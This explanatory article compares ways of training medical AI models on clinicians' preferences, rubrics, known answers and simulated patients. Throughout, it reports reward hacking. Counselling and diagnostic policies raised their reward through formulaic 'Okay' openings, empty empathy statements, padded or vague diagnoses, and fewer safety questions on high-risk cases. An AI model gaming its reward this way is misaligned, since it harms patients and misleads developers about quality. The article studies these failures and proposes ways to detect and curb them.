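The clearest medical example comes from the health company Sword Health. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter counselling model against a Bradley-Terry reward model, which was trained on roughly 30,000 samples reflecting the preferences of clinical psychologists. They tested the counselling model on MindEval, where it counsels simulated patients and an AI judge scores each conversation from 1 to 6.

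The reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The table compares the best checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) with the average over the last quarter of training. Its last column shows a second training run that added penalties for faults found during training.

| Criterion | Reward only, best checkpoint | Reward only, late in training | With penalties, late in training |
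|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.32 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| Therapeutic relationship | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| Natural, unformulaic communication | 3.29 | 2.52 | 3.66 |
| Overall | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |

About half of the overall fall comes from formulaic communication, which made the policy much more irritating. Clinical accuracy fell by only 0.12 points, so the policy perhaps became slightly less competent. The exact sizes of these falls are uncertain because language models played the patients and judged the conversations, but scores from two other AI judges also peaked early and then declined.

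The share of replies starting with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Replies also became longer and often stacked several questions. In one conversation, the counsellor asked whether the user managed to pause before reacting to an irritation, and the user answered that the irritation "kinda took over". The policy trained on the reward alone recapped the user's week, brought up a family brunch and offered three exercises to choose from. The policy trained with penalties asked what it had looked like when the irritation took over.

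Over-optimisation occurred even though clinicians supplied all of these preferences, so excluding AI raters does not prevent it. Pairwise comparison may be part of the cause. A psychologist who compares two replies has no reason to reject one for starting with "Okay", and can't see that most of the policy's other replies start the same way.

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, Dynalize, looks for such patterns during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies and describes a fault that the reward seems to encourage. A second model checks every new reply for the faults on the list and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each one it finds. Several of these penalties are debatable because they target explanations of why an exercise works, which some patients would want. Clinicians could review the list before it affects training.

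Models have exploited other medical rewards in other ways. Early in training, the policy in *Doctor-R1* raised its empathy score by repeating empathetic statements that carried little information. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), models added rare diseases to every list of diagnoses and gave diagnoses so vague that they matched many diseases.

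### What different preference rules did to medical policies

The rule for choosing the better reply can also change how a policy conducts a consultation. In *Integrating Physician Diagnostic Logic into Large Language Models*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built preferences from a flowchart of a medical consultation, a method they called preference learning from process feedback (PLPF). In the flowchart, the doctor should first gather information, then give a diagnosis or recommend tests, and then explain the treatment. Three further rules require the doctor to explain decisions, answer the patient's questions and actively seek information.

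The method works in four steps:

1. Annotators score parts of online consultations from 0 to 2 on each rule, and the developers train a model to predict the scores.
2. For each of 4,000 dialogues, the developers take a real doctor's reply and have ChatGPT write an alternative, along with a continuation of the conversation.
3. The scoring model rates both versions. A step counts for much less if the doctor skipped an earlier one. With the weights in the follow-up study, a diagnosis that would earn 2 points earns 0.2 if the doctor has not gathered information first.
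4. The developers label the higher-scoring reply as preferred and train the policy with DPO.

Dou and colleagues tested the policies on 72 textbook cases with a simulated patient who volunteered little. Each conversation lasted up to five rounds, and two doctors marked it against a checklist. Diagnostic accuracy rose from 39.1% to 56.7% for a policy based on Baichuan and from 33.8% to 54.4% for one based on Qwen. Similar gains on two base models make chance an unlikely explanation, although the sample is small.

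The first version of the paper, by Dou, Jin and colleagues (2024), contrasts this with a gain of only 2.2 points from preferences for more comprehensive replies. That figure matches the gap between the Baichuan model before preference training and DISC-MedLLM, an existing medical model that scored 41.3%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the preference rule, because DISC-MedLLM is another team's finished model and the two versions of the paper conflict on whether it had the same base model.

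DISC-MedLLM also declined to give a diagnosis in 20.9% of cases, which the test counted as failures. When the follow-up study excluded these cases, DISC-MedLLM scored 54.1%, against 56.6% for the flowchart policy on the same cases. Most of the apparent advantage of flowchart preferences over comprehensive ones therefore came from the flowchart policy giving a diagnosis more often. With real patients, declining to diagnose may sometimes be the better choice.

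The follow-up offers a cleaner comparison. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LLM-based Data Annotation Strategies for Medical Dialogue Preference Alignment*, started from the same 4,000 unlabelled pairs and had GPT-4 label them in three ways. In the first, it chose the better reply directly. In the second, it scored both replies against the flowchart. In the third, which they call agent ranking, it wrote a consultation plan for the particular patient and then chose the reply that fitted the plan better. The table shows the percentage of checklist items each policy completed.

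| Labels used | Baichuan: key symptoms | Baichuan: key tests | Baichuan: diagnosis | Qwen: key symptoms | Qwen: key tests | Qwen: diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 26.3 | 39.1 | 15.9 | 30.1 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4's direct choice | 6.6 | 42.2 | 44.2 | 14.5 | 41.1 | 47.9 |
| Flowchart | 24.1 | 41.1 | 56.7 | 25.9 | 44.1 | 54.4 |
| Agent ranking | 32.1 | 58.6 | 67.5 | 40.3 | 57.2 | 63.7 |

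After training against a reward based on GPT-4's direct choices, the Baichuan policy collected fewer symptoms than before. GPT-4 had favoured ChatGPT's replies, which seldom contained questions, while the flowchart favoured the doctors' replies. Diagnosis still improved, probably because the policy recommended more of the right tests. A developer who looked only at diagnostic accuracy would have missed that the policy had become worse at taking a history.

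Agent ranking did best, but it changed the training examples as well as the labels. In about 60% of pairs, GPT-4 found that neither reply fitted the plan better, so it wrote an improved reply under another prompt. Each of these pairs then became three training pairs. Because the policy had more and better examples, the table can't show how much the planning itself contributed.

When Dou and colleagues used the improved replies without GPT-4's direct choices between the original replies, the policy collected 54.5% of key symptoms but answered patients' direct questions less well than before preference training. Adding the direct choices restored the quality of its answers but lowered symptom collection to 32.1%. A policy can ask too many questions as well as too few, so the preference data needs examples in which the right reply simply answers the patient's question.

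These results date from 2024, and newer AI raters may rate questions more highly than GPT-4 did. Developers can check this using the pairs that both clinicians and the AI rater have labelled.

### What written principles changed

General written principles may have less effect than a detailed procedure. In *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback* (Redgate, Bean and Mahdi, 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet played a doctor, a patient and a critic. After a first conversation, the critic gave the doctor feedback, and the doctor then talked to the patient again. The critic followed detailed guidelines on patient-centred communication, guidelines on empathy, an instruction to give feedback to a doctor, or no principles.

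The detailed guidelines did best at building a relationship, sharing decisions and responding to emotions, according to 215 people recruited online. They brought no clear gain in gathering or providing information. The guidelines did worse than using no principles at making sure that patients knew how to look after their health.

This is weak evidence that principles can't improve history-taking. The question about gathering information asked whether the patient had a chance to ask questions, not whether the doctor asked useful ones. There were also only eight final conversations, one for each set of principles with each of two patients. The 215 raters make the scores for those conversations more precise, but don't show how the principles would work with other patients. Redgate and colleagues also didn't train a model on the feedback, so repeated small improvements couldn't add up.

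### Credit for a question that pays off later

Rating one reply at a time undervalues questions. Suppose reply A asks the parent about the child's breathing and reply B explains how to manage a fever at home. A rater scores A at 0.4 and B at 0.6, because B is immediately useful. After A, the parent mentions that the child is struggling to breathe, and the next reply sends them to hospital and earns 1.0. After B, the breathing problem doesn't come up, and the next reply earns 0.5.

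Dou and colleagues' look-ahead score adds the scores of later replies to the current reply's score, multiplying each later score by a discount once for every round of delay. With a discount of 0.9, A scores 0.4 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.30 and B scores 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.05, so A, the question, ranks higher.

The Baichuan policy's diagnostic accuracy was 47.7% when its labels were based on the immediate reply alone and 56.7% with the longest look-ahead tested. The share of key symptoms collected also rose, from 18.9% to 24.1%. The order of the steps also mattered. When all six rules counted equally, a longer look-ahead raised symptom collection from 5.1% to 19.7%, but accuracy stayed at about 43%.

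One continuation per reply gives only a crude estimate of a question's value. If one feverish child in 20 is struggling to breathe, asking about breathing will seem pointless in 19 of 20 continuations. Raters would need to see several possible answers, or at least know how dangerous the rare answer is. AMIE's reward stage is limited in the same way, because its dialogue preferences and practice prompts both concern only the doctor's next reply.

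Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common algorithm for training on a reward for only the outcome of the whole conversation. It runs several conversations on the same case and makes everything the policy wrote in the better ones more likely. A useless question in a conversation that ends in the right diagnosis therefore gets as much credit as the decisive one. When the reward also includes a penalty for each question, asking fewer is often the easiest way to raise it.

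Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, observed this in simplified simulated tasks where they could calculate the best strategy. In a prescription-renewal task, they taught a model to gather information carefully, then trained it with GRPO on outcomes alone. Its average score rose from 0.32 to 0.43, but the number of questions it asked per case fell from 2.8 to 1.3. Its score on high-risk cases fell from 0.20 to 0.03, though the test had only seven such cases, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

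In a diagnostic task, they added a bonus for every question that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. On the 35 moderate-risk cases, the share in which at least one of 12 attempts scored close to the best possible rose from 38% to 67%. The strength of the bonus needs tuning, however. In a third task, on drug dosing, the best strategy needed about three questions, but the policy asked 1.2 at a strength of 0.03 and 4.1 at a strength of 0.2.

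Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *PCQC*, compare questions with alternatives that the policy did not ask. At one point in a consultation, the policy writes four questions. A simulated patient with access to the full record answers each one, and another model estimates the probability of the correct diagnosis after each answer. A question's credit is its probability minus the average of the four, divided by their standard deviation. If the probabilities are 50%, 30%, 30% and 30%, the first question gets +1.5 and each of the others gets −0.5.

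Across four sets of test cases, this raised average diagnostic accuracy from 58.7% with outcome rewards alone to 63.1%, with a third fewer questions. The number of questions alone is a poor measure of a policy, because a policy that asks fewer may be asking better ones, as here, or guessing, as in the prescription task. The method also looks only one answer ahead, so it undervalues a question that becomes useful only after a second one. It gives credit only for helping the diagnosis, so a question that mainly reassures a frightened parent gets no credit.

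Training on longer conversations does not by itself solve the credit problem. In another experiment by Baldo and colleagues, the policy wrote up to four replies per conversation and was rewarded with their average score from the reward model. MindEval scores again peaked and then fell while the reward rose. Averaging helps a question only if the reward model gives higher scores to the replies that follow it.

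### Monitoring during training

Developers can't detect over-optimisation from the reward, because it rises whether or not over-optimisation is occurring. They need measurements from outside the reward model, taken at regular checkpoints on the same set of prompts. The table lists five such measurements.

| Measure | Warning sign | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' preference for the current policy | Flat or falling while the reward rises | Too few comparisons |
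| Reply length | Longer replies to the same prompts | Replies now include necessary warnings |
| Questions asked | Very few per consultation, or several in one message | Better-chosen questions |
| Referral rate | More low-risk or fewer high-risk patients referred | Corrected over- or under-referral |
| Repeated wording | The same opening or structure in most replies | A standard safety message |

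The most important check is to have clinicians blindly compare new replies from the current policy with the starting model's replies to the same prompts. At the earlier prices, 100 comparisons cost about $830 and take a little over four hours. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large problem.

Developers should compare the result with the reward model's prediction. If the reward model predicts that clinicians will prefer the current policy to the starting model in 90% of pairs, but they prefer it in 60%, the policy has still improved, but much of the gain in reward does not reflect clinicians' preferences. A policy can stay ahead of the starting model long after its quality has peaked, so clinicians should compare it with the best earlier checkpoint too.

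The overall referral rate can be misleading. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test patients need urgent care. The starting model refers 40 of them and 100 of the other 950, or 14% of all patients. A later checkpoint refers 30 of the 50 and 210 of the others, or 24%. The later checkpoint looks more cautious, but it misses 20 urgent cases instead of 10. Developers therefore need to count referrals separately for each level of risk.

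That requires a test set with many high-risk cases. A random sample contains too few, as in Murphy and Saenz's diagnostic test, where only two of 60 cases were high-risk. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in correct referrals from 90% to 80%, developers need about 200 high-risk cases for each of the two versions they compare, or somewhat fewer if both versions are tested on the same cases.

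Developers should stop training when clinicians' preference for the policy has not improved over two or three checks, or earlier if the policy gets worse at handling high-risk cases. They should then keep the checkpoint that clinicians rated best, which may not have the highest reward. Choosing the highest of several noisy ratings overstates the checkpoint's quality, so the chosen checkpoint needs a final test on new cases.

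If clinicians often disagree with the reward model and their disagreements share a feature, such as several questions stacked in one reply, the developers need new labels. Clinicians compare new pairs of replies from the current policy, much as QuarkMed's annotators do for helpfulness. The developers then add these pairs to the training data, retrain the reward model and resume policy training from a checkpoint saved before the decline.

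Relabelling once may not be enough. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model with about 15,000 extra pairs targeting the faults they had found, but MindEval scores still peaked and then fell, this time with mostly different faults. They had used their old penalties and reward model to choose the winners in those pairs, so fresh comparisons by psychologists might have worked better. Accuracy on held-out pairs did not predict the fall, as it was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% after. Developers therefore need to repeat the clinician comparisons each time they train against a new reward model.

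## Rewards from written criteria, known answers and simulated patients

A reward model learns what clinicians value from their votes, and developers have to recheck what it has learned after every retraining. They can avoid this by having clinicians list what a good reply contains, by checking replies against a known answer, or by having the policy question a simulated patient whose diagnosis is already known. Clinicians then supply criteria and answers instead of votes, and an AI rater or a simple rule does the scoring.

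### How HealthBench scores a reply

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring a single reply. In medicine, the method comes mainly from OpenAI's HealthBench (2025). It contains 5,000 realistic conversations developed with 262 doctors in 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in total according to TechRound. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes something a reply should not contain.

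Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used HealthBench to test the AI summaries in Google's search results. They quote two of its criteria, under which a reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

The AI rater, GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the highest possible total. Suppose the feverish child's parent gets this reply: "Keep offering her drinks. Has she been drinking normally today?" The criteria below are invented.

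| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | +8 | No | 0 |
| Asks whether the child is drinking | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Advises giving fluids | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Recommends aspirin | −9 | No | 0 |
| Total | 18 possible | | 10 |

The reply scores 10/18, or 56%. If it also recommended aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children, it would score 1/18, or 6%. Unlike a reward model's score, these scores can be interpreted without comparing one reply to another, so two dangerous replies can both score badly.

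A reply that listed the warning signs but didn't ask a question would score 13/18, or 72%. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides in advance whether questions or warnings matter more, which physicians often disagree about. A reply that did both would score 100%, so a rubric tends to reward replies that cover everything.

Agnoli and colleagues checked the AI rater on 3,000 examples that physicians had also graded. They used macro-F1, which averages how well a rater identifies met criteria and how well it identifies unmet ones. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians, and physicians scored 0.681 against one another, so GPT-4.1 can stand in for a physician about as well as another physician could. AI raters can still be lenient or favour their own text.

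OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It uses clinicians' real conversations with a chatbot, and at least three physicians reviewed each example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). The benchmark deducts points for length, so a model can't raise its score just by padding. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 and physicians 43.7, although the physicians had unlimited time and web access. In September, OpenAI added a benchmark for mental health conversations, built with more than 80 licensed experts, according to its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

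### Who writes the criteria

A clinician-written rubric costs $59, about as much as seven pairwise votes, assuming the earlier pay rate and the writing pace in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*. It can score any number of replies to the prompt it was written for, but not replies to other prompts, whereas a reward model can score replies to prompts that no clinician has seen. Clinician-written rubrics are therefore affordable for a test set but expensive for training.

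Clinicians can save time by editing a draft rubric. For *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, a language model drafts each rubric from the original physician's reply. Physicians then revise it repeatedly until they have no more changes. They remove criteria that fit only the original reply, so that a different but equally good answer can score well. The rubric also limits reply length because the consultation platform does.

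Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, reuse criteria that physicians wrote. For each new dialogue, their method, ORBIT, finds similar HealthBench conversations and gives their rubrics to a language model as examples. The model then writes roughly a dozen criteria for the new dialogue. During reinforcement learning, an AI rater checks each reply against these criteria, and the reward is the sum of the points.

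They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, and tested it on the 1,000 most difficult HealthBench conversations (HealthBench-Hard), which they had kept out of the examples.

| HealthBench-Hard score | Before training | 2,000 dialogues | 28,000 dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 7.0 | 27.5 | 37.3 |
| Completeness | 0.8 | 38.1 | 48.9 |
| Context awareness | 0.0 | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| Accuracy | 24.1 | 31.8 | 38.1 |
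| Communication quality | 57.5 | 45.3 | 42.1 |

The score on conversations that call for more context rose from 8.5 to 50.5, so rubrics can teach a policy to ask questions. But completeness improved far more than accuracy, and communication got worse. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to safety constraints in the criteria. It may also be a side effect of rewarding each additional point a reply covers.

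The physicians' examples seem to have helped. In a smaller comparison, the policy scored 17.9 when a model with retrieved examples wrote the criteria and 10.7 when a model without them did. But both the examples and the test came from HealthBench, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the kind of criteria it uses. A physician who reviewed 60 cases considered 90.7% of the generated criteria clinically meaningful.

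### ConRub-Med: criteria that three models agree on

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, use no clinicians to write criteria. They rely on agreement between models from three companies:

1. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write 20 to 30 criteria for a question, using a reference answer where one is available.
2. A fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, removes criteria with medical or logical errors and groups those that mean the same thing.
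3. The developers keep a group only if all three models contributed to it, and turn it into a single criterion.
4. They keep at most ten criteria per question and add two general ones, for factual correctness and appropriateness.

This produced 59,378 criteria for 5,166 prompts. At $59 per rubric, clinicians would have cost about $305,000.

Two medical experts compared these consensus criteria with criteria from a single model on 17 questions, without knowing which were which. Both rated 99.3% of the consensus criteria clinically relevant, against about 86% of the single model's. But requiring agreement can discard a useful criterion that only one model thought of, such as a rare warning sign. The experts judged only the criteria on the list, so their ratings don't show what was missing.

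The AI rater, Qwen3-32B, scores each criterion +1 if the reply covers it correctly, 0 if the reply omits it and −1 if the reply gets it wrong. The reward is the average of these scores. Suppose a long reply gets two of three criteria right and one wrong, while a short reply gets one right and omits the other two. Yes-or-no scoring would give the long reply 2/3 and the short one 1/3, but three-way scoring gives both 1/3, so guessing at the other two criteria no longer raises the reward. All criteria count equally, so a wrong dose lowers the reward only as much as a wrong detail about how common the disease is.

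### Breaking ties with a pairwise comparison

Zhu and colleagues trained the policy with GRPO on groups of eight replies per prompt. With GRPO, the policy learns only from differences in reward within a group, so it learns nothing when all eight replies get the same reward. The share of tied groups rose from 2.8% in the first pass through the data to 7.7% in the third, mostly because every reply got full marks.

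In a tied group, the developers pair the eight replies at random. Qwen3-32B receives the question, the criteria and both replies in a pair, and outputs A, B or "same". It then compares the replies again in the opposite order. If it picks the same reply both times, training makes that reply more likely and the other less likely. Otherwise the pair has no effect.

In one tied group, two replies calculated a radiation dose rate, for which the correct answer was 2.14 millirem per hour. The AI rater judged that both met all seven criteria, even though one then converted the result wrongly and gave 7,690. The correct reply won the pairwise comparison regardless of which reply was shown first.

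Most comparisons did not produce a winner:

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| "Same" | 2,923 |
| Answer changed when the order was swapped | 314 |
| Same reply chosen in both orders | 120 |
| Invalid output | 31 |

More answers changed (314) than stayed consistent (120), so comparing each pair only once would have added many preferences that depended on the replies' positions. The longer reply won in exactly half of the 120 consistent choices, which suggests little length bias.

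The next table shows the effect of adding each part. The medical average covers HealthBench-Hard and five tests of medical knowledge and diagnosis. The last column shows how well the model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard | Medical average | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 46.0 | 87.3 |
| Criteria from the best single model for each score | 26.0 | 48.9 | 82.8 |
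| Consensus criteria | 32.7 | 49.3 | 45.3 |
| With three-way scoring | 36.4 | 51.5 | 44.4 |
| With pairwise tie-breaking | 39.0 | 51.8 | 74.7 |

The full method slightly exceeds ORBIT's best score of 37.3 with less than a fifth of the prompts. But HealthBench-Hard accounts for about 94% of the gain in the medical average, and the other five tests improved by an average of only 0.4 points. The training therefore mainly taught the policy to write answers that score well on rubrics and added little medical knowledge.

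The 30-point recovery in instruction following is hard to explain, because tie-breaking affected only 90 of 15,456 groups. Zhu and colleagues trained each version once, so differences between runs could account for much of the recovery. They also used no KL penalty.

The full method's replies were much too long for a chatbot. Late in training, they averaged about 4,500 tokens, or over 3,000 words, and the other versions compared produced even longer ones. The length penalty started only at 6,144 tokens. The parent of a feverish child needs a much shorter answer, so a developer would have to set a far stricter limit.

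### Known diagnoses and simulated patients

A rubric for a single reply does not measure whether a question was worth asking. In *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) reward whole consultations instead. Their system, DoctorAgent-RL, trains a seven-billion-parameter model to question a simulated patient, played by another language model with a hidden medical profile. The profiles come from real Chinese online consultations, so doctors had already supplied the diagnoses and recommendations.

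The reward for a consultation has three parts:

- Accuracy earns up to 10 points, five for the diagnosis and five for the recommendation, depending on how many words match the doctor's.
- Each question earns 1 point if the patient answers it and loses 2 if the patient refuses, which is meant to discourage repeated or unhelpful questions.
- Breaking the format rules for questions costs 2 points each time, and failing to give a diagnosis within the allowed number of turns costs 5.

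Suppose the policy asks six questions, the patient answers five, and the policy then gives the right diagnosis. If its recommendation matches the doctor's with a word score of 0.4, the reward is 5 × (1 + 0.4) + 5 − 2 = 10.

Counting matching words takes little compute and isn't affected by an AI rater's preferences, but it can be badly wrong about medical meaning. If the doctor wrote "bacterial pneumonia", an answer of "viral pneumonia" gets half the points for diagnosis, although the treatment differs. "Stomach flu" gets no points when the doctor wrote "gastroenteritis", although the two terms mean the same thing.

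The reward for questions is also crude, because it depends on whether the patient answers, not on whether the answer helps. A policy that asked nine answerable questions and then got everything wrong would earn 9 points, almost as much as the successful consultation earned. The trained policy does not seem to have exploited this much. It asked fewer questions than a version trained only to imitate doctors, whose average score for diagnosis and recommendation was 6.5% lower.

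Feng and colleagues gave each training consultation a random limit of 2 to 10 turns. When they trained with a fixed limit instead, the policy kept to that number of turns even when they later changed the limit.

Simulated patients allow thousands of practice consultations, but they are easier to diagnose than many real people. Feng and colleagues had a language model add likely symptoms to each profile based on the diagnosis, which makes the cases more typical of their disease. They acknowledge that the simulator can't fully reproduce emotions or inconsistent descriptions. A frightened parent, for example, may forget to mention the most important symptom or contradict an earlier answer.

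They therefore also tested the policy on 20 real patients, and its diagnosis matched exactly for 14 of them (70%). With so few patients, the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. The reward gives no extra weight to emergencies, so it penalizes missing a heart attack no more than missing a cold.

### Combining rules with learned preferences

The Chinese company Baichuan combined rule-based rewards with a reward model trained on expert-informed preferences for its medical model, *Baichuan-M1* (2025). The two can complement each other, since a rule can check an exam answer and a reward model can judge an explanation's tone. But the developers have to put the two rewards on a common scale. If a correct answer adds 1 point but a more pleasing style can add 3, the policy gains more from style than from being right.

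Before any reward training, Baichuan's medical experts also selected more than 200 authoritative sources, from textbooks to clinical guidelines. Language models turned some of this text into exam questions, answered them without seeing the source, and then corrected the answers against it. A single guideline chosen by the experts could therefore yield many checked answers, which Baichuan used for pretraining rather than as rewards.

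*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines criteria and comparison differently. Its AI rater first identifies how two replies differ, then writes weighted criteria for that pair and scores the difference on each from −2 to +2. Suppose one reply to the parent is much better on warning signs (+2, with weight 3) and slightly worse on tone (−1, with weight 1). Its overall score is (3 × 2 − 1 × 1) / 4 = 1.25, so it wins.

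Domain experts can change the general instructions for writing criteria without retraining a reward model. The method saves computation by comparing one randomly chosen reply with each of the others in its group, so eight replies need seven comparisons instead of 28. The published tests are general, so it is unclear how well the AI rater would detect the differences that matter to clinicians.

### What each reward captures and misses

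| Reward | Clinicians' main work | Captures best | Often misses | How a policy can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Voting on pairs | Tone and overall judgment | Dangers that voters overlook | Length, formatting, stock phrases |
| Rubric | Writing or approving criteria | Specific facts, questions and dangers | Harms nobody listed | Mentioning everything that might earn points |
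| Known answer | Supplying the answer | A correct result | How the policy treats the patient | Vague answers that match many diagnoses |
| Simulated patient | Supplying or checking cases | Questions that pay off later | Unusual or confused patients | Habits that work only on the simulator |

Pairwise votes work better when several replies are acceptable and differ in tone or emphasis. A clinician can pick the kinder of two ways to deliver bad news without defining kindness. A stock phrase can easily satisfy a criterion such as "shows empathy", and many different replies would get the same point for it.

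Rubrics are better than pairwise votes at catching dangers that clinicians can foresee. When HealthBench's physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the Google summaries that Agnoli and colleagues tested contained one. A pairwise vote would record such a claim only if the voter noticed it and the other reply was better. But rubric writers can't list dangers they don't expect, and the policy may produce new ones during training. General criteria, such as ConRub-Med's check for factual correctness, help only if the AI rater recognises the error.

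A reward model needs clinicians' votes at the start but then scores replies very cheaply, whereas a rubric requires the AI rater to check every criterion for every reply. ConRub-Med's training required about 1.4 million such checks, which would cost roughly $1,300 at the price per judgment in *JHealthBench-L*. Clinicians would charge far more than that to write the rubrics, so the main saving comes from having AI write the criteria. An unnoticed omission also does the most harm at that step.

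### What developers say about physician feedback

OpenAI works with more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses, according to its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Their feedback becomes "rubrics and evaluation criteria that help researchers measure" response quality. OpenAI writes that the feedback also informs how ChatGPT responds, but does not say whether it uses the feedback to train a reward model, as a direct reward or only to guide training decisions. The 700,000 reviews are therefore not comparable with a set of preference labels such as AMIE's.

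OpenAI also uses comparisons for evaluation. It had physicians write answers to representative health conversations, and a separate panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the physicians' across 3,500 responses.

Google has published more details about training only for the 2025 version of AMIE, not for its August 2026 video system. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), another AMIE study, uses rubrics to evaluate the system. Raters compare its diagnoses with an answer key, and each case also has a reference management plan for tests, treatments, referrals and follow-up.
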